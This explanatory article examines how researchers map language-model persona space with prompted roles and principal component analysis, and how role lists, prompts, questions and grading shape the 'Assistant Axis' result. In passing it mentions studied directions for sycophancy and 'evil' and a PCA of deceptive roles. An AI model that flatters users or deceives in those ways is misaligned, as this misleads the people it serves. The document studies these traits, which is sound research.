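# Mapping the persona space of language models with prompted roles and principal components: what the method can and cannot show

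## How a map of persona space is made

In research on language models, a persona is the character a model speaks as in a given response. For example, a chatbot that usually explains tax rules in a polite, neutral voice takes on a different persona when told to talk like a pirate. Models can play many characters because, during pre-training, they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and so learn to imitate many kinds of author and speaker. During post-training, the developer pushes the model towards one helpful, professional character, the default Assistant, which users get unless they ask for another persona.

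Several groups have looked for personas in the numbers a model computes while it writes. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes earlier work that studied one trait at a time and found separate directions for "evil", sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). To map persona space, researchers instead prompt a model to play a long list of characters, record an average internal state for each, and calculate the directions along which those averages differ most.

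The best-known map of this kind comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026), which studied three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the parameter count in billions. Open-weight means that the developers publish the parameters, so outsiders can examine the model's internals. In all three models, characters seemed to differ most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Whether this result reflects language models in general or the study's design depends on details of the procedure.

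### Activations and system prompts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. The model uses the final list to predict the next token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In the models Lu and colleagues used, each activation contains several thousand numbers.

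An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers, and Beckmann and Butlin describe measuring how far a point lies along a direction as dropping a perpendicular onto it. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often assume that meaningful properties correspond to directions. Lu and colleagues assume this too, though they expect it to hold only in part for something as complicated as the Assistant.

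The method also uses system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation to tell the model how to behave throughout, such as "You are a ghost". If a model's average activations under that prompt differ from its average activations under "You are an accountant", the two characters have different locations in the space. A map needs many such locations, and the differences between them must come only from the characters.

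### From a list of roles to a set of vectors

Lu and colleagues developed a list of 275 roles, each with a short description, iteratively with Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. The list includes occupations (analyst, editor, librarian), stock characters (jester, hermit, prophet) and things that are hardly characters (wind, virus, swarm). They think the list is probably incomplete.

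A language model wrote five system prompts for each role, each meant to bring out a different aspect of it. In the template's example, a programmer, one prompt stresses encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages and another stresses a love of debugging. Using five prompts makes a role's position on the map less likely to reflect the quirks of a single wording.

The model answered the same 240 questions under every system prompt. If the ghost had been asked about death and the accountant about tax, the map would have separated topics as well as characters. With a shared list, the questions contribute roughly equally for all roles, and a later step removes their contribution. Five prompts times 240 questions gives 1,200 responses, or rollouts, per role and 330,000 per model before filtering.

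Models do not always do as the system prompt asks. A chat model told to be a ghost may reply that it is an AI and cannot be one. So a second language model, acting as judge, graded every rollout from 0 to 3:

| Grade | What the response does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses to answer |
| 1 | Declines the role but offers help with related tasks |
| 2 | Identifies as an AI while showing some attributes of the role |
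| 3 | Plays the role fully, with no mention of being an AI |

The grades determine which rollouts enter a role's average, so the average depends on how one model grades another model's text. The grades also seem to explain why the published analysis of 275 roles yielded 448 components for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. This type of analysis cannot yield more components than it has input vectors, so many roles must have contributed more than one vector, presumably one average for the fully played responses and another for the partly played ones.

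The next step turns text into geometry. For each rollout that survives the filter, the researchers take the activation at a middle layer for every token of the response and average over the tokens. They then average over the rollouts. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, reuse the procedure and write it out. In slightly simplified notation, the role vector for role $r$ is

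$$v_r = \frac{1}{|K_r|} \sum_{i \in K_r} \left( \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} h_{i,t} \right)$$

Here $K_r$ is the set of rollouts kept for the role, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $h_{i,t}$ is the activation at token $t$ of that response. The inner average comes first, so every response has equal weight regardless of its length.

The average includes only the response tokens. It leaves out the system prompt, including the word "ghost", although the model uses the prompt as it writes and the response's activations will contain traces of it. Averaging also discards the subject of each question, the order of the words, and any change of voice halfway through an answer. It keeps whatever stays roughly constant across hundreds of responses in one role. That may be the character, or it may be something that occurs alongside the character, such as frequent short sentences or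 archaic words.

Last comes centring. Any two role vectors from the same model are alike in most respects, since both come from a fluent chat model answering the same questions. To remove the common part, the researchers subtract the mean of all $R$ role vectors from each one:

$$\tilde{v}_r = v_r - \bar{v}, \qquad \bar{v} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} v_r$$

After this step, each role vector shows only how that role differs from the average role. The average depends on which roles are on the list, so a different list would move the map's origin.

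### Principal component analysis, by formula and by hand

The result so far is a cloud of several hundred points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to describe the shape of such a cloud, and biologists use it to plot gene-expression data in the same way. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of unit length along which the centred points vary most:

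$$u_1 = \underset{\|u\|=1}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u \cdot \tilde{v}_r)^2$$

PC2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, PC3 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to both, and so on. These components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \tilde{v}_r \tilde{v}_r^{\top}$, the directions that satisfy $C u_k = \lambda_k u_k$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along its component, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of total variance that the component explains.

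With four roles and two dimensions, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the role vectors are (10, 7) for an evaluator, (6, 7) for a consultant, (4, 5) for a bard and (4, 1) for a ghost. Their mean is (6, 5). Subtracting the mean from each vector gives (4, 2), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (−2, −4).

For the covariance matrix, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 24, and dividing by four gives 6. The second coordinates also give 6. The products of the two coordinates are 8, 0, 0 and 8, which average to 4. So

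$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues solve $(6-\lambda)^2 - 16 = 0$, which gives 10 and 2. The eigenvector for 10 has equal coordinates, so PC1 is the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). It explains 10/12 of the variance, or 83%, compared with half for either original coordinate alone.

| Role | Centred vector | Position on PC1 | Role loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 0.95 |
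| Consultant | (0, 2) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Bard | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Ghost | (−2, −4) | −4.24 | −0.95 |

The last column holds the role loading, which is the cosine similarity between a role vector and a component. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Loadings ignore length, so a role can have a high loading without lying far out along the component. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so PC1 could equally be (−0.71, −0.71), which would put the ghost at the positive end.

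The calculation didn't use the names of the roles, which a person added to the table. Readers will want to describe PC1 as running from "fantastical" to "professional", but "poetic" to "plain" would fit the calculation equally well. The calculation also doesn't take into account which distinctions matter to the researcher. As *Comparative study of unsupervised dimension reduction techniques* points out for the gene data, PCA uses only variance, so it works best when those distinctions account for much of the variance.

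### The result in three models

PC1 of the real role vectors has professional roles at one end. In Gemma, these include engineer, reviewer, planner and evaluator, while the roles at the other end include bohemian, hermit, wraith and bard. Anthropic lists consultant, analyst and generalist at the professional end, and ghost and leviathan at the other. Its fellowship programme and another called MATS supported the work.

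Lu and colleagues also recorded each model without a role and placed the average on the map. This average, the default Assistant, lies near the professional end of PC1, 3% of the roles' full range from the edge. That position and the kinds of roles around it are the reason for reading PC1 as a measure of closeness to the Assistant.

Models can be compared by their role loadings on PC1. The PC1 directions cannot be compared directly, because activations in Gemma and Llama are lists of different lengths whose entries have no common meaning. Each model has one loading for the ghost, one for the librarian and so on. These lists of loadings correlate above 0.92 for every pair of the three models, though all three played the same roles and answered the same questions.

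Beckmann and Butlin describe PC2 in Qwen and Llama as running from collective beings such as "swarm" and "hive" to individuals such as "teenager", and they note that components after PC1 can be specific to one model. Explaining 70% of the variance takes four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

### The Assistant Axis is not PC1

Lu and colleagues define a second direction, and much of the confusion about their result comes from treating the two as one. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the fully role-playing role vectors:

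$$a = v_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{r \in F} v_r$$

where $F$ is the set of role vectors built from fully played responses. This is a contrast vector, the general name for a direction found by subtracting one group's mean from another's. It takes no account of how the roles differ among themselves.

The four-role example shows how PC1 and the Assistant Axis can differ. If the default Assistant is at (11, 5), its position on PC1 is 3.54, between the consultant and the evaluator and near the end of the range, much as in the real models. The Assistant Axis is (11, 5) minus (6, 5), or (5, 0), which points along the first coordinate, while PC1 points along the diagonal. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. They also rank the roles differently. The bard and the ghost tie on the Assistant Axis, but on PC1 they are as far apart as the bard and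 the consultant.

That figure is realistic. Lu and colleagues report a cosine similarity between PC1 and the Assistant Axis above 0.71 at the middle layer they used, and above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the overlap is large and needs an explanation. The two directions still differ substantially, because at a similarity of 0.71, about half of the squared length of the Assistant Axis is perpendicular to PC1.

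Published accounts often fail to distinguish the Assistant Axis from the first principal component (PC1). Anthropic's summary defines the axis in a figure caption as the mean difference between the Assistant and other personas, then uses the same name for PC1 a few lines later. Beckmann and Butlin also call PC1 the Assistant Axis. The January 2026 abstract of *The Assistant Axis* likewise described the leading component of persona space as an Assistant Axis. The abstract of the later conference version makes only the safer claim that such an axis exists in the models' activation space.

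The contrast vector and PC1 provide different evidence. Subtracting one mean from another always produces a direction, whether or not it is important, and this one separates the Assistant from the average role by construction. PC1 is computed from the spread of the roles, without looking for the Assistant, so the discovery, if there is one, is that the Assistant lies at one end of it. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector for future use because PC1 may not have the same meaning in every model. They had found such a case in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release than the Llama 3.3 70B of their main analysis, where the default activation did not fall at one end of PC1.

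### Four readings of a shared leading axis

If three models, given the same roles, have leading components that look alike and have the default Assistant near one end, at least four explanations fit. Each could account for part of the pattern, but they predict different results if someone changes the study.

The pattern could hold for language models in general. Anthropic leans towards this view, writing that the pattern's presence in all three models suggests "something generalizable about how language models organize their character representations". If so, closeness to the Assistant should remain the leading component with other reasonable lists of roles, other prompts and other models.

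The leading component could be an artifact, a pattern that comes from how researchers built the study and not from the models. PCA describes the variation in its data, and a list with many professionals and many ghosts and bards builds in a contrast between those groups. Three models given the same list might agree because of the list. Some evidence supports this explanation. When Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, put the same 240 questions to models playing 75 social roles, from worried parent to World Bank president, the leading component tracked social scale and the default Assistant sat towards the middle.

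The direction could instead be real but mislabelled. The roles near the Assistant are also sober, competent and law-abiding, and tend to use plain expository prose. The component might measure any of these properties, with the Assistant at the end only because it shares that property. Mahadik and Skapars ran the procedure on eight deceptive roles, seven honest ones and a default Assistant. PC1 separated the honest roles from the deceptive ones, and the default fell near the honest cluster. Someone who looked only at the Assistant's position might have called that component Assistant-likeness too. If the direction is real but mislabelled, it should still appear when the models or prompts change, but a test that distinguishes between the candidate properties should favour another label.

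Finally, the pattern might not hold for other models. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B are all dense models, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. None was a frontier model, and none worked through a problem in writing before answering (Qwen 3 can, but Lu and colleagues switched that mode off). The method requires access to activations, which limited the choice to models that developers had published. Three models this similar could share a leading component that a larger model, or one with a different design or training, lacks.

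## How the choice of roles shapes the leading component

If the shared PC1 is an artifact, the list of roles is its most likely cause. *The Assistant Axis* did not sample its 275 roles from any defined population of characters. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance across the roles it is given, so the number of roles of each kind helps determine which direction becomes PC1.

### How group sizes enter the variance

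Suppose a fraction $p$ of the roles lies at distance $d$ from all the others along some direction. Put the others at 0 and this group at $d$, which makes the mean $pd$. Roles in the group are then $(1-p)d$ from the mean and the others are $pd$ from it, so the split contributes a variance of

$$p\,(1-p)^2 d^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 d^2 = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

The distance $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of character under the prompts used, while the fraction $p$ depends on whoever wrote the list of roles. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the two groups are equally large, and falls to 0.0475 when one group has 5% of the roles.

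Two hypothetical lists of roles differ only in their shares of ordinary roles, fantastical roles and collective beings such as swarms. In both lists, fantastical roles lie at distance 4 from ordinary ones, and collective beings lie at distance 6 from ordinary ones in a perpendicular direction.

| | Variance from fantastical roles | Variance from collective roles |
|---|---|---|
| First list: 30% fantastical, 5% collective | 3.36 | 1.71 |
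| Second list: 5% fantastical, 40% collective | 0.76 | 8.64 |

On the first list, PC1 separates fantastical characters from the rest. On the second, it separates collectives from individuals. The model has not changed, and neither has the distance between any two kinds of character. (If no role belongs to both groups, the two coordinates are slightly correlated, which tilts PC1 away from the pure direction by about 12 degrees on the first list and 3 on the second.)

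A much smaller change would also be enough. If fantastical roles stay at 30% of the list, the collective split overtakes the fantastical one once collectives exceed about 10%. On a list of 275 roles, that means replacing fifteen roles with collectives, which raises the number of collectives from 14 to 29.

The choice of roles does not always determine which distinction comes first. If one distinction had ten times the distance of another, a single role out of 275 would be enough to put it first, however evenly the other distinction divided the list. A distinction with a far larger distance than all others will lead on almost any list that includes it. Whether closeness to the Assistant is such a distinction is an empirical question, and it can't be settled from the share of variance that PC1 explains, because that share depends on both $p$ and $d$.

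In the real data, each kind of role's share of the PCA input depends on how the model played the roles as well as which roles were listed. If the model played a role fully in some responses and partly in others, that role could enter the PCA twice, as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot" did. Based on the number of vectors for Qwen 3 32B, at least 188 roles were counted twice.

The Assistant Axis also depends on the list of roles, because its formula subtracts the mean of the role vectors. If the default Assistant sat among the ordinary roles in the example, the axes computed from the two lists would be 71 degrees apart. If it were also 10 units away from every role in a third direction, they would be 13 degrees apart. The more the Assistant differs from all the roles in a way that the roles do not differ from one another, the less the axis depends on the list.

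### A list ordered by social scale

Qin and colleagues came closest to a direct test by keeping much of the procedure but replacing the list of roles. Their 75 roles are split evenly across five levels of social scale: individuals (a homesick student, a tenant facing eviction), local groups (a volunteer fire chief), organizations (a museum director), institutions (a central bank governor) and nations or global bodies (a UN ambassador). They reused the 240 questions and again averaged activations over the response tokens. One of their four models, Qwen 3 32B, is also in the main analysis of *The Assistant Axis*, and both teams read its activations at the middle of the network.

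They then defined a Granularity Axis, the mean of the institution and nation roles minus the mean of the individual and group roles. This is a contrast vector, and the organizations play no part in it. Separately, they ran PCA on all 75 roles without using the levels. In all four models, the two methods gave nearly the same direction:

| Model | Cosine similarity of Granularity Axis and PC1 | Level nearest the default Assistant |
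|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.97 | Organization |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.98 | Organization |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | Institution |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | Organization |

The Granularity Axis overlaps only slightly with the Assistant Axis. In the two 8B models, their cosine similarity was 0.23 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, which when squared gives an overlap of 5% and 12%. After Qin and colleagues removed the Assistant direction from the role vectors, what remained of the Granularity Axis still had a similarity to PC1 of 0.94 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama.

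The default Assistant sits close to one end of PC1 for the 275-role list, but near the middle of the Granularity Axis. Along that axis, it ranked at the 44th percentile of the roles in Qwen 3 32B and at the 57th in Llama 3.1 70B.

The variance formula predicts this kind of result. The 75 roles are all people with recognisable positions in society, with no ghosts, bards or swarms. Fantastical characters therefore have a share of zero, and the split between them and ordinary characters adds no variance. This is compatible with the earlier finding about 275 roles, but because the two lists give different leading components in the same model, that finding depends on the choice of roles as well as on Qwen 3 32B.

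Other differences between the studies weaken the comparison. Three of Qin and colleagues' five prompt templates name the role's level, for example by calling the character an "Organization entity". Many role descriptions also mention scale: the geopolitical strategist "Thinks in decades and across continents". The template in *The Assistant Axis* has no such label for closeness to the Assistant. The ordering by level held for each template separately, including the two that don't name the level, although those still contained the descriptions. It also held when the model read identical text under every role.

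The filters differed too. For their two larger models, Qin and colleagues kept every response, regardless of grade, and computed one vector per role. Stricter filtering barely changed the ordering in the 8B models. Differences in prompts and filters probably do not explain why the leading component is scale for one list and something like Assistant-likeness for the other. But a clean test would run both lists through the same prompts and filter in one model.

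Five independent raters checked the levels using the role descriptions, without seeing the original labels or any results. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their median judgment matched the original label for 88% of the roles and was one level higher for the other nine. With the raters' labels, the Granularity Axis matched PC1 slightly more closely in every model. "Social scale" therefore fairly describes how these roles differ, at least as the role descriptions present them.

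The statistical tests gave a more mixed result. For the two 8B models, the researchers shuffled the level labels among the roles 20,000 times and rebuilt the axis from each shuffle. Only about one shuffle in a thousand produced an axis that matched PC1 as closely as the real one did. The roles' positions along the real axis had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with their levels, but 13% of the shuffles for Qwen and 7% for Llama did at least as well, so the correlation is not significant at the usual 5% level for either model. The axis is built from the labels and then scored against them, so even meaningless labels often produce a good ordering. The gap between institutions and nations was not significant in any of the tests.

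The match with PC1 is therefore the stronger evidence. But the raters judged the same 75 roles that the researchers had chosen, and every shuffle kept those roles. Both checks test whether the component is named correctly, but they can't show whether social scale would still be the leading component if the list had contained other roles.

### Six instructions to an assistant, and two lists of traits

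A much smaller list gave yet another PC1. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, studied six personas in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their main method trains a classifier to detect a persona in the activations, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats this until detection falls to chance. They also ran PCA on the six personas' average activations, using a design with two personas in each of three categories:

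| Category | Personas | Component that runs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Refuses to answer; frustrated | PC1 |
| Identity | Responds in Chinese; Indian assistant | PC2 |
| Stylistic | Uses emoji; writes in capitals | PC3 |

Malik and ElSherief conclude that the models probably have a global structure for personas that matches these categories, but the PCA only weakly supports this. Each component puts the two members of a category at opposite ends, while a model that organised personas by category might be expected to put them close together. There are also only 15 ways to sort six personas into three pairs, so a chance match with the design is plausible. The ordering of the personas was fairly stable across layers, with average rank correlations of 0.85 for PC1 and 0.70 for PC2 and PC3, but every layer's PCA used the same six personas.

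The prompts on this list could vary little in closeness to the Assistant because all six describe an assistant, as in "You are a frustrated assistant". In Mahadik and Skapars's work, PC1 likewise followed the contrast that the researchers had built into their honest and deceptive lists.

Lu and colleagues found a similar leading component when they repeated their procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. For each trait, they subtracted the average activation when the model suppressed the trait from the average when it showed the trait. PC1 again had qualities one would expect of the Assistant at one end (conscientious, methodical, calm) and qualities that developers discourage at the other (flippant, mercurial, bitter). They take this as support for their reading of the role map, and it does show that the pattern is not limited to the list of roles. However, they developed both lists with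 Claude Sonnet 4, so both could reflect the range of characters that model tends to generate.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used a different list of traits and measured them differently, deriving vectors for 385 pairs of opposite traits from texts describing contrasting behaviour. Two components explained 59% of the variance, and pairs such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise had high loadings. The researchers liken the two components to the social and intellectual axes that a 1968 study found in people's judgments of trait words. The maps may overlap, since "diligent" would fit the Assistant's end of the other trait map. But someone who saw only the 385 pairs would have no reason to name a component after the Assistant.

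### Real directions in an order set by the list

These results can be read in two ways. A model may have many real directions along which characters differ, with the list of roles determining which one has the most variance. Closeness to the Assistant and social scale would then both be facts about Qwen 3 32B. Alternatively, the result may come from the list itself, because researchers choose roles that differ in some respect, the model follows the prompts, and PCA recovers that difference.

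The Granularity Axis offers some evidence for real directions. The first component matched the levels even though PCA was not given them. The organizations, which were not used to build the axis, fell between the smaller and larger levels in all four models. Qin and colleagues also wrote matched sets of roles for eight policy domains, such as housing and education, built an axis from seven domains and tested it on the eighth. The levels were mostly in the right order, although the roles in every domain came from the same sentence templates.

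In the 275-role map, PC2 in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings to individuals, even though nobody built the role list around that contrast. This may or may not be the direction that came first for Qin and colleagues, since a swarm and a central bank governor have little in common beyond scale. Comparing the two directions in Qwen 3 32B would show whether they are the same.

The argument for the second reading is that directions are easy to find. A capable language model can probably represent almost any difference that a prompt can describe, so a list of roles that varies strongly in one respect should usually produce a component for it. The social-scale list and the honest–deceptive list were each built around the contrast that PC1 then recovered. The 275-role list is a harder case because its makers wanted variety and did not set out to vary closeness to the Assistant. Still, a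 request for a wide range of characters could easily produce many sober professions and many exotic beings but few ordinary people with no particular expertise, which would build in a contrast unintentionally.

Applying each axis to the other list of roles would help test these readings. If both directions are real, the Granularity Axis should sort the 275 roles sensibly by scale, and the Assistant Axis computed from the 275 roles should rank the 75 social roles by how much they resemble the Assistant. If a direction is only a by-product of its own list, it should do poorly on the other one. Qwen 3 32B would be the natural model to use, since both teams have already run it with the same questions.

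On present evidence, the directions are probably real, but their order is not a property of the model. The claim that closeness to the Assistant is a direction in persona space can be true or false of a model, but the claim that it is the main direction is neither true nor false until someone specifies the population of characters.

### Whether few components mean good coverage

Lu and colleagues suspect that their list of roles misses some dimensions of persona. But they note that a small number of components explains most of the variation, which suggests that they have "at least captured important components of this space". Beckmann and Butlin also rely on the low dimensionality, which they take as a sign that personas form a structured space rather than just a collection of separate directions.

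The argument has some force for the second purpose. If each of the 275 roles differed in its own unrelated way, explaining 70% of the variance would take about 190 components. The actual figures are four, eight and 19, so characters as different as an accountant and a leviathan must share much of their variation.

However, the argument does not show that the list covers the full range of characters. A kind of character missing from the list contributes no variance, so it cannot add to the number of components. A narrow list will therefore tend to look low-dimensional. If a list had only two kinds of role, each at a single point, one component would explain all of the variance, however many other kinds the model could play.

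A low-dimensional map can still omit an important component, as the 75 social roles used by Qin and colleagues show. PC1 alone explains 46% of the variance among these roles in Qwen 3 32B, so their map is low-dimensional too. But their list could not have revealed the contrast between consultants and ghosts that is the leading component of the other map. If they had reasoned from low dimensionality in the same way, Qin and colleagues could have concluded that they had captured the important components of persona space despite this omission.

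A better test would take role vectors for characters that were not used to build the map, project them onto the existing components and calculate how much of their variance the components explain. If the first eight components of the 275-role map in Qwen 3 32B also explained about 70% of the variance among the 75 social roles, the claim of good coverage would be much stronger. If they explained 20%, the original list of roles would have missed most of what distinguishes the new characters.

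Lu and colleagues took 18,777 ordinary Assistant responses to prompts from LMSYS-CHAT-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. They attribute the remainder to the content and syntax of the responses. That is plausible, since the conversations cover many subjects, but the remainder could also include persona dimensions that the components miss. These percentages can't be used to tell how much each source contributes, and they are based on responses from only one persona.

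### What resampling, reweighting and sampling would fix

Researchers could check how far the leading component depends on the list in several ways, and each would answer a different objection.

Resampling tests whether a few unusual roles drive the result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) prompted Qwen3 models with 1,000 personas and recalculated how widely the variance was spread on repeated draws of 80% of them. But resampling cannot detect a bias in the overall mix of roles, because each draw has roughly the same mix as the full list. For example, if 14 of 275 roles are collectives, an 80% draw of 220 roles will contain about 11, which is still 5%.

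Reweighting deals with composition directly. Instead of counting every role equally, the researcher gives role $r$ a weight $w_r$, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

$$C_w = \sum_r w_r\,(v_r - \bar{v}_w)(v_r - \bar{v}_w)^{\top}, \qquad \bar{v}_w = \sum_r w_r v_r$$

PCA then runs as before. In the invented example, giving the fantastical, collective and ordinary groups a third of the weight each would give the two splits variances of 3.56 and 8.00. The collectives' split would have the larger variance on both lists, because with equal weights only the distances matter. Reweighting requires no new responses from the model, so a researcher with the saved role vectors could try hundreds of weightings in minutes and report how much PC1 changes.

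In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) prompted three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with about 2,000 personas: 1,500 from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic persona descriptions, and 500 literary characters. They found that professional personas formed dense clusters while fictional ones were scattered, and that the space seemed to curve differently around the two kinds. Uneven sampling could produce this difference in curvature, but the difference remained when they compared personas with similar numbers of close neighbours.

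Xu and colleagues also estimated that their personas vary along 15 to 23 dimensions. This is a local measure that allows for curvature, so it is not directly comparable with the number of components that explain 70% of the variance. It does suggest that a broad list of personas varies in more ways than a handful of directions can describe. But the researchers still shaped the mix by choosing three synthetic personas for every literary character and favouring literary characters with rare combinations of traits.

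Sampling from a defined population would remove that discretion and allow researchers to compare the sample with its source. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalised assistants that does not map activations, drew 1,000 personas from a source of 100,000 adults and made this comparison. Women made up 51.1% of the source and 52.8% of the sample, and the largest gap in education was 2.3 percentage points, for people with graduate degrees. No one can make such a comparison for the 275 roles because they have no source population.

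Personality psychologists faced a similar problem when choosing which traits to measure. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, which *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes as the idea that language encodes the most important differences between people. This let them take trait words from a dictionary instead of inventing a list. The Big Five, the standard model of human personality, came out of this approach. The equivalent for language models would be to draw characters from pre-training text or from the roles that users request.

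Even a principled source can produce a map that isn't useful. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) started with 2,818 trait adjectives from the lists behind the Big Five and grouped them automatically by meaning. These groups described online communities poorly, while a model built from 50 adjectives that psychologists commonly use for the Big Five distinguished the communities well. Dictionaries contain many near-synonyms for some traits and few for others, so a list of trait words represents traits unevenly.

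Roles could also reasonably be sampled from more than one population. A sample of adults would contain no ghosts, a sample from novels would contain some, and a sample from role-play websites might contain many. Each could give a different PC1, which would be correct for its population. A developer who wants to know how a deployed model's persona varies would do best to sample from users' requests, while someone studying what a model retains from pre-training would sample from the training text. If closeness to the Assistant were PC1 in both samples, and remained so under a wide range of role weights, the choice of roles would no longer plausibly explain that result.

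## What the system prompts, questions and filter add

Even a perfectly sampled list of roles contains only names. To turn "ghost" into a vector, researchers need instructions that make a model act like a ghost, questions for it to answer, and a rule for deciding which answers to include. Each of these can change the role's position in the persona space.

### One model's idea of each character

For each role, Lu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped create the roles, a template containing the role's name and description. The template asked Claude to write five system prompts, 40 questions that might bring out the role, and a scoring rubric for the judge. The rubric restates the description in Claude's "own words", and the template requires it to be consistent with the prompts and questions. But every role answered the same 240 questions, so Claude's idea of a particular role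 affected the data mainly through the prompts and the rubric.

This consistency makes mistakes hard to notice. If Claude thinks of ghosts as mournful, it will write prompts for a mournful ghost and a rubric that describes one. The judge was a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, but it used Claude's rubric. Using five prompts does little to correct this, because the template's instruction is to vary the aspects of the role and not its character traits, so a cheerful or spiteful ghost is unlikely to appear.

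The published prompts for professions describe people who are good at their jobs. One of the template's example programmers "comprehensively explains the complexities of different libraries". For a later test, the same procedure produced a judge who "follows established legal principles and precedents" and a psychologist who works "through systematic assessment and analysis". With small changes, these could describe a helpful chatbot. A prompt for a lazy judge would describe the same profession but would probably produce quite different activations. Some of the closeness between professions and the default Assistant may therefore come from the way Claude described the professions. Researchers could test this by writing prompts for a careless version of each profession and checking whether it stays at the Assistant's end of PC1.

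### What the questions can draw out

Lu and colleagues wanted questions that an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer differently. The 240 questions include requests for opinions ("How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"), advice about a small business that is losing money, an explanation of facial recognition, and a description of "what it's like when you finally understand something complex".

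Questions about opinions and conduct reveal more about a character's attitudes, values and tone than about what it knows or can do. An accountant and an auditor may have the same view of colleagues who steal credit, and differ only when given a ledger to check. The questions also put every character in the same situation, answering a stranger, so a request for business advice makes even a leviathan an adviser. Characters may differ more in how much they behave like an assistant in this setting than they would in, say, a scene where two characters argue.

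*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) measured how much the choice of questions matters. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B played six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. Each role answered 15 questions from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and contained something a neutral assistant would not have written. With a role prompt, Qwen succeeded on 80% of the questions in the role's own field, but on only 26% of the rest.

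The activations reflected the role more than the text suggested. The researchers built one vector for each role from questions in its own field and another from the other questions. In Qwen, the two vectors for the same role had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.37 for vectors from different roles. In Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. Activations from questions outside a role's field can usually identify the role, which supports using a shared list of questions. Llama's cashier was an exception, since in one setting only 10% of its vectors from outside questions were closest to the cashier's own average. A role's position also depends partly on what the researchers asked, because a similarity of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of 38 degrees between the two vectors.

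### What the grades separate

The difference between grade 2 ("somewhat" role-playing) and grade 3 ("fully" role-playing) is whether the response identifies as an AI, however vivid the performance. A response that argues like a zealot but mentions being a language model gets a 2. A response to the consultant prompt that gives ordinary advice and never mentions AI could get a 3, even if the default Assistant would have written the same words. Any such responses would move the consultant's vector towards the Assistant simply because the prompt had no effect.

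The rubric that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used avoids this problem by requiring something distinctive, but it is harder to apply. One of the researchers graded a sample of answers near the boundary between scores of 2 and 3 without seeing the scores from the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, and agreed with it on 78% of the answers. It should be easier to judge whether a response mentions being an AI.

Lu and colleagues let a role enter the PCA once for each grade that at least ten of its responses received, so at least $n - 275$ roles must appear twice in a set of $n$ vectors. Neither grade can have more than 275 vectors, which limits the fraction $f$ that come from "somewhat" role-playing:

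| Model | Role vectors | Roles appearing twice (minimum) | Possible range of $f$ | $f(1-f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 173 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.237–0.250 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 188 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.241–0.250 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 102 | 0.27–0.73 | 0.197–0.250 |

Suppose identifying as an AI moves any role vector a distance $s$ in the same direction. This adds a variance of $f(1-f)s^2$ along that direction, by the same formula as for two groups of roles. In all three models, $f(1-f)$ must be fairly close to its maximum of 0.25, so statements such as "I am a language model" add nearly as much variance to the PCA as a two-way split at that distance can.

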